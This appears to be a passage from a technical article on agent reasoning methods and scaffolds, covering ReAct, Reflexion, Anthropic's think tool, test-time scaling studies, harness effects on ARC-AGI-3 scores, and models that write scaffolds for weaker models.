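Anthropic ran a removal test on a much larger prompt, the standing instructions for its programming agent, Claude Code. It deleted more than 80 percent of them with no measurable loss on its coding tests, according to *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). The deleted text was therefore redundant on those tests. An increase in accuracy would have been evidence that the text was interfering with the model's work. The company had also found conflicting instructions about code comments, which took the model effort to reconcile.

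The useful comparison for a refinement loop is a single call at a higher effort level that costs the same. If the single call does as well, the model can already refine its answer internally. If the single call's accuracy levels off as spending rises while the loop's keeps improving, the loop is worth keeping, at least for the hardest questions.

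## Using the methods in agents that act with tools

An agent alternates between model calls and tool calls, so a developer can add reasoning at more than one point. Thoughts written between actions are a form of chain-of-thought. A principle or plan written before the first action serves the same purpose as step-back prompting, and a review of a failed attempt before the next attempt is a form of self-refinement.

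### The methods in one bug fix

Suppose an agent has to repair a billing program that crashes whenever a customer places an order in December. It can search the code, edit files and run the project's tests. ReAct, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, has the model alternate between reasoning and acting, with each tool result feeding into the next thought. A run might go like this:

| Thought | Action | Result |
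|---|---|---|
| The due date may be wrong. Find the code that calculates it. | Search for "due date" | A function adds 1 to the month |
| December is month 12, so this gives month 13. It should give January of the next year. | Edit the function | File saved |
| Check the change. | Run the tests | 11 pass, and 1 fails because 31 January becomes 31 February |
| Some months are too short. Use the last day of the month instead. | Edit the function and run the tests | All 12 pass |

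The thoughts work like the steps in a chain of thought, except that the text before each one includes facts from outside the model. The bug report didn't mention January, and the agent learned about that fault from the failed test.

The program around the model stops it after each action, runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt for the next call. The model therefore reprocesses every earlier thought at each step. Twenty thoughts of 100 tokens cost 4 cents to write at Claude Opus 5.5's prices, but reprocessing them in later calls adds 19,000 input tokens, or 7.6 cents, unless the provider discounts repeated text.

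A step-back call would come before the first action. If the developer prompts the model for the general rules that apply when a program moves a date forward by a month, the model might answer that the year changes after December and that months differ in length. The agent could then address both faults from the start and avoid a round of editing and testing. On other tasks, the agent may have too little information at the start to name a useful principle, and the call would work better after the first search.

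Zheng and colleagues tested step-back prompting on questions rather than agents, and the independent tests from 2025 also used tasks without tools. These results don't show whether the method helps an agent, so a developer who wants to use it in one would have to test it.

Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, is used after a failed attempt. The model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the program includes it in the prompt for the next attempt. Suppose the agent had stopped after fixing the December fault, and the project's tests then failed. Its reflection might be "I fixed only the case in the bug report. Run all the tests before finishing." The second attempt would start from the original code, with that reflection in the prompt.

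Reflexion requires a signal that the attempt failed and a way to start over. Some of the early Reflexion experiments took the signal from an answer key, as Huang and colleagues pointed out, but in a software project, tests can provide it. A customer-service agent that refunds the wrong order may have neither. The customer might not complain for days, and by then the reflection can only help with later customers.

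### How tool results change the case for refinement

Self-refinement without external feedback often fails because the model can't identify which of its answers need changing. An agent can get that information from a tool, such as a test suite. If the tests fail, the code needs more work, and the error message often points to the fault. If they pass, the agent can leave the code alone and avoid breaking what is already correct.

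Suppose an agent writes 100 patches (sets of changes to the code) and 60 are right. All 60 pass the tests, and 32 of the 40 wrong ones fail. The agent revises only the 32 that failed. If it repairs half of them, it ends up with 76 right patches without having broken any of the original 60. The 8 wrong patches that passed will stay wrong however many rounds the agent runs. Accuracy therefore can't exceed 92 percent, and it will probably level off lower because some revised patches will pass the tests while still wrong.

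*Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) compares a scaffold called iCAT-Agent with others running the same model on real bugs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, another set of software issues, iCAT-Agent fixed 145 issues that the scaffold SWE-agent missed, while the reverse was true for 10. Many of the bugs that only iCAT-Agent fixed were complex and required running the code and refining the patch. Its lead over Claude Code with GPT-5.4 was smaller, with 82 issues fixed only by iCAT-Agent and 36 only by Claude Code.

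iCAT-Agent tended to over-engineer simple fixes, which sometimes hurt its results on easy bugs. In one case, a program still looked something up under its old name after a renaming. The right fix was to change one line, which a minimal scaffold called mini-SWE-agent did.

A search engine gives weaker feedback than a test suite. It can supply facts that the model lacked, but the model still has to judge whether its draft agrees with them. Feedback also has to arrive before the agent takes an irreversible action. For refunds, the agent could draft the transaction, and a program could compare it with the order record before the refund is issued.

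### Anthropic's think tool

In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reason at length in its extended thinking mode, but it did so before starting its response. Much of what an agent needs to think about arrives later, in tool results. That March, Anthropic published a workaround called the "think" tool, which the model calls like any other tool, passing its reasoning as the input. The tool only gives the model a place to write before its next action, without fetching information or changing anything.

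Anthropic tested the tool on tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark. In the airline part, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate rose from 37.0 percent without the tool to 57.0 percent with the tool and a prompt that gave examples of how to reason about customers' requests. In the retail part, which has simpler rules, the tool alone raised the rate from 78.3 to 81.2 percent.

Much of the 20-point airline gain may have come from the examples alone rather than the tool. Without the examples, the tool helped much less and did about as well as extended thinking. Anthropic did not test the examples without the tool or together with extended thinking. It advised using such examples to show the model how to break complex instructions into steps and how to check that it has all the information it needs.

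The improvement also held when Anthropic required the agent to succeed in every run of a task, for up to five runs. Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly on this measure. An agent with a 57 percent chance of completing each task would complete only 6 percent of them five times in a row. An agent that always completes half the tasks and has a 14 percent chance of completing each of the rest also averages 57 percent, but would complete about 50 percent of them five times in a row.

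On SWE-bench, a similar tool produced a small but statistically significant improvement, averaging 1.6 percent in a comparison of 30 runs with the tool and 144 without. Anthropic found no benefit when the agent needed only one tool call, when it could make several calls at once, or when the instructions were simple.

Anthropic later added a notice to the article recommending extended thinking over the think tool in most cases, because extended thinking had improved and offered similar benefits with better integration. Like "Let's think step by step", the think tool became mostly unnecessary once developers had built the behavior into the model. The examples may still be useful, since Anthropic continues to recommend worked examples for models in thinking mode.

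### Longer runs and more attempts

Giving an agent more computation doesn't reliably improve its results. In February 2026, *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* tested ten models on 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks, covering search, programming, reasoning and tool use. Benchmarks usually offer an agent only the tools that suit the task. In this test, every agent could see the tools for all the tasks, as a general assistant would. With all the tools visible, average scores fell for all ten models, from 48.4 to 45.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 60.9 to 47.1 percent for GPT-5.

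The researchers then made the runs longer by prompting each agent to keep working whenever it tried to finish, until the conversation reached a set length. Accuracy usually rose at first, then leveled off or fell, though for some agents it fell from the start. On search tasks, Qwen3-235B improved significantly with each increase from 64,000 to 112,000 tokens, but not with the increase to 128,000.

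Individual tasks switched back and forth between solved and unsolved as the runs grew longer. The researchers suggest that the accumulated history can lead an agent away from an answer it had already found. They also note that each longer run started from scratch, so an agent could take a worse route by chance. Chance can explain why individual tasks switch, but it shouldn't lower the average, because it helps as often as it hurts, so the growing history better explains the decline.

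With two of the models, the researchers also had the agent summarize its history before each turn, or revise its approach after feedback from GPT-5. The feedback raised scores, most in programming, but making runs longer still stopped helping after a certain point. Because the feedback was another model's opinion, the experiment doesn't show what would happen with feedback as reliable as a good test suite.

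Allowing an agent to continue is also different from forcing it to. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with limits of 15, 30 and 50 messages on tasks such as predicting which of four papers would be cited most. The agents could search a fixed collection of earlier evidence and answer whenever they were ready. Higher limits generally improved their results, although the value of tools depended strongly on the task. The two studies used different tasks, but they suggest that a generous limit is safer than an instruction to keep going.

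In the study of ten models, running an agent four times on the same task instead of once raised the chance of at least one success by about half, on average. But the agents were poor at recognizing which run had succeeded. They judged each run separately, compared runs in pairs and took majority votes, but each method did worse than choosing a successful run whenever there was one. The researchers call this shortfall the verification gap. In some cases, accuracy fell as the number of runs increased.

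GPT-5 was generally a worse judge of the runs than the models that had produced them, and it rejected some correct ones. The researchers suspect that a model can more easily assess its own way of working. Leniency might also explain the result, because the score for judging one's own runs counted only correct runs, so a model that approved everything would have scored perfectly.

A real test can close much of the gap, as the example cases did when Yang and colleagues used them to choose between two programs. Without such a test, a developer should measure how often the agent picks the right run before paying for several runs.

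### One changed instruction

The agents in that experiment kept going because a program prevented them from finishing. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tried almost the reverse by encouraging an agent to pause. Rodionov ran the agent, which used OpenAI's Codex software, on interactive games, mazes and command-line tasks without adapting it to any of them.

One version of the prompt instructed the model, "Continue working until you have completed your task." The other instructed it to continue while confident, and to stop and report back if it met a problem or was unsure. A script rather than a person handled the reports, reminding the model of the goal and suggesting that it reread the task description if necessary. The model then carried on in the same conversation.

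The games came from ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the ARC grid puzzles. An agent has to discover the rules of each game by playing. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes compared with people. The table gives average scores in percent on 25 public games, with token use in millions in parentheses. Input tokens count for less than output tokens in the token figures.

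| Model and reasoning effort | Keep working | Stop and report | Stop and report, with scripted resets | Specialized agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 (9.4) | 34.9 (14.2) | 45.9 (42.2) | 53.2 (64.1) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 (16.1) | 52.4 (20.2) | 61.4 (45.5) | 71.1 (63.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 (16.3) | 77.3 (16.6) | 84.6 (18.4) | 92.2 (27.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 (15.3) | 91.0 (18.0) | 93.3 (18.9) | 97.9 (26.3) |

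The stop-and-report instruction raised scores by 1.37 to 7.29 points and token use by 2 to 52 percent. It also improved results in seven of eight comparisons on the mazes, which Rodionov had not used when choosing the wording. On Terminal-Bench, scores changed by anywhere from a loss of 1.50 points to a gain of 2.25, or only one or two of the 89 tasks.

The script's replies contained no criticism, so the gains did not come from better feedback. A pause may help by leading the model to reconsider a failing approach, or just by adding more reasoning at a difficult moment. Rodionov's experiment can't separate these explanations because the two versions used different amounts of computation.

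After losing a game, the player has to reset it to try again. The task description already told the agent to do this and to avoid resetting at other times. Rodionov instead told the model never to reset and had the script do it after each loss. This recovered 34 to 60 percent of the gap between the general agent and one specialized for these games. The specialized agent also sorted its observations by level and attempt, and it required the model to keep a written account of how each game worked.

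The script gave the model no new information about the games, so a fixed rule can work better in code than in a prompt. The script tripled token use with GPT-5.5 at high effort, but added only 5 to 11 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the increase may be due to better performance, since an agent that reaches more levels plays for longer.

Rodionov also tested whether agents benefit from experience by having them complete seven tutorial mazes before the scored one. The tutorials lowered GPT-5.5's score in all four comparisons, by 2.4 to 8.5 points. They raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by a little over 2 points at extra-high effort and had mixed effects at maximum effort. A Reflexion note is much shorter than a record of seven mazes, but a developer should still check that material from earlier attempts improves the next one.

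### Model or scaffold

At extra-high effort, GPT-5.5 scored 71.1 percent on the games with the specialized agent, using 63.6 million tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.8 percent at the same setting with the plain general agent, using 16.3 million tokens. In this case, using a better model worked about as well as using an elaborate scaffold and took about a quarter of the tokens.

Rodionov also cites a broader comparison, Exgentic, in which Bandel and colleagues ran five agent architectures with five models on six benchmarks. Among the closed-source models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in scores than the architecture did, although the architecture still made a difference for any given model.

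The same model can score very differently with different scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8 percent with mini-SWE-agent, 63.2 percent with SWE-agent and extra tools, and 63.7 percent with a vendor's own scaffold, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). The runs may have differed in other ways, such as how many retries they allowed.

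Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, estimated how much each part contributes to the scores on two public leaderboards. The statistical model treats the log-odds of solving a task as the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty, with

ability = model effect + scaffold effect + effect of the particular pair.

Estimating the effects of the model and the scaffold separately requires runs of the same model in several scaffolds and of the same scaffold with several models. Among the SWE-bench Verified runs that met this condition, the model accounted for 81 percent of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 14 percent, and the particular combination of the two for 5 percent. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the shares were 88, 8 and 4 percent. The SWE-bench estimate is rough because it rests on only 35 runs, and the scaffold's share could be anywhere from 2 to 39 percent.

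Scaffolds can explain a small share of the variance in scores and still make a useful difference. Leaderboards mix weak and strong models, which makes the differences between scaffolds look small. By Bulut's estimates, replacing an average scaffold with one a standard deviation better would raise the chance of solving a task from 50 percent to about 72 percent on SWE-bench Verified and about 62 percent on Terminal-Bench. Improving the model by a standard deviation instead would raise it to about 91 and 82 percent. These figures don't prove cause and effect, because the teams chose their models and scaffolds together.

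A scaffold that suits one model may not suit another. In Bulut's comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53 percent, in the software company EPAM's scaffold. GPT-4o scored only 26 percent in that scaffold, but 38 to 39 percent in two others. Developers should therefore test a model in the scaffold they plan to use.

Such a test can use a small part of a benchmark. Bulut used 25 tasks, selected one at a time to match the agent's ability, to predict its full SWE-bench Verified score with an average error of 3.2 points. That is accurate enough to tell a strong agent from a weak one, but not to detect a gain as small as the think tool's on SWE-bench.

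Scaffolds can also differ in which tasks they solve. In *ReCreate*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared five open-source scaffolds, all using GPT-4o, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 relatively self-contained issues that focus on fixing bugs (*SWE-bench*, 2023). The best scaffold solved 147 issues and the others solved between 102 and 119. Together the scaffolds solved 184 different issues, but all five solved only 52 of them.

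Hao and colleagues conclude that the best scaffold missed 37 issues that GPT-4o could solve. Some of those misses may be luck, because an agent can solve different issues each time it runs. Suppose a single scaffold always solves 120 issues and has an even chance on 54 others. It would also average 147, and five runs would together solve about 172. To measure how much the variety of scaffolds adds, we would need to run the best one five times. A developer would also need a way to pick the right patch from the five, so the verification gap applies here too.

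### What the agent remembers between actions

The largest effect of a scaffold on a current model was measured on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses for the same model on non-public games. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The adapted harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between calls and to condense long conversations. The table shows scores and total costs at four of the six reasoning settings.

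| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness (%) | Score, adapted harness (%) | Cost, standard harness (thousand dollars) | Cost, adapted harness (thousand dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 49.8 | 23.5 |

With the adapted harness, the effort setting hardly affected the score. The runs were also cheaper, and they used 49 percent fewer tokens on games that the model solved in both harnesses. An agent that loses its reasoning after an action has to reconstruct much of it from its notes.

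The standard harness lowered the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, even more. The model scored 7.8 percent, which The Decoder attributes to the harness discarding its reasoning after each action. In Rodionov's agent, which kept the conversation going, the same model scored at least 70.8 percent. Rodionov used the public games, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the choice of games alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

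The gap remained with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 100 percent, which it reached with the adapted harness. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3 percent for the standard harness. ARC Prize reports both kinds of score because the standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with the features its provider built for it.

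A developer building a product will usually care more about the second. Before adding thoughts, plans or reflections to an agent's prompt, it is worth checking that the scaffold includes the model's earlier reasoning in each call. If it doesn't, fixing that may help more than any new instruction.

### Scaffolds that models write for other models

Developers can also have a model write the scaffold. Hu and colleagues introduced automated searches that kept designs mainly by score. In Hao and colleagues' ReCreate, a model reads the full records of an agent's runs, looks for the causes of success and failure, and edits the agent's prompts, tools, workflow or memory.

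ReCreate resembles Reflexion, but its lessons apply to a whole kind of task instead of one retry. It collects proposed changes from a batch of tasks and keeps those that seem useful in general. In one case, agents had saved their code changes in a way that left the submitted patch empty, and adding a check before submission raised the pass rate by more than 2 percent. In data-science tasks, agents often measured a predictive model's accuracy on the data they had used to train it, which suggests a rule telling them to set some data aside for testing.

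In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models such as Claude Opus 4.7 write scaffolds to help weaker models answer questions about what people in a story or scene believe or want. Each strong model received 195 sample questions with answers and could revise its scaffold after testing it on them. The best finished scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy on a 3,900-question test set from 49 to 91 percent.

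Most of the improvement came from giving the weak model less to work out. Longer reasoning and more samples contributed less. The successful scaffolds moved unreliable reasoning into code, used separate procedures for different benchmarks and enforced a strict answer format. For example, suppose Anna puts a ball in a box and leaves the room, and Ben then moves it to a drawer. Anna still believes that the ball is in the box. Once the events are in a structured form, a program can track who saw each move and work out where Anna thinks the ball is, without further reasoning by the model.

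Some of this gain depends on the benchmarks. BigToM, one of the four benchmarks, builds its questions from templates, and the best scaffolds reduced them to rules that may not work on questions from real users. Even these scaffolds made many of their errors on questions about what one person thinks another believes, and on some that required inferring a goal from someone's actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was stronger to begin with, gained less than GPT-5.4-mini.

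The strong models wrote better scaffolds at higher reasoning effort. For a task with a regular structure, a developer may therefore get more from spending money on a strong model to write the scaffold once than on longer reasoning by a weak model for every question.
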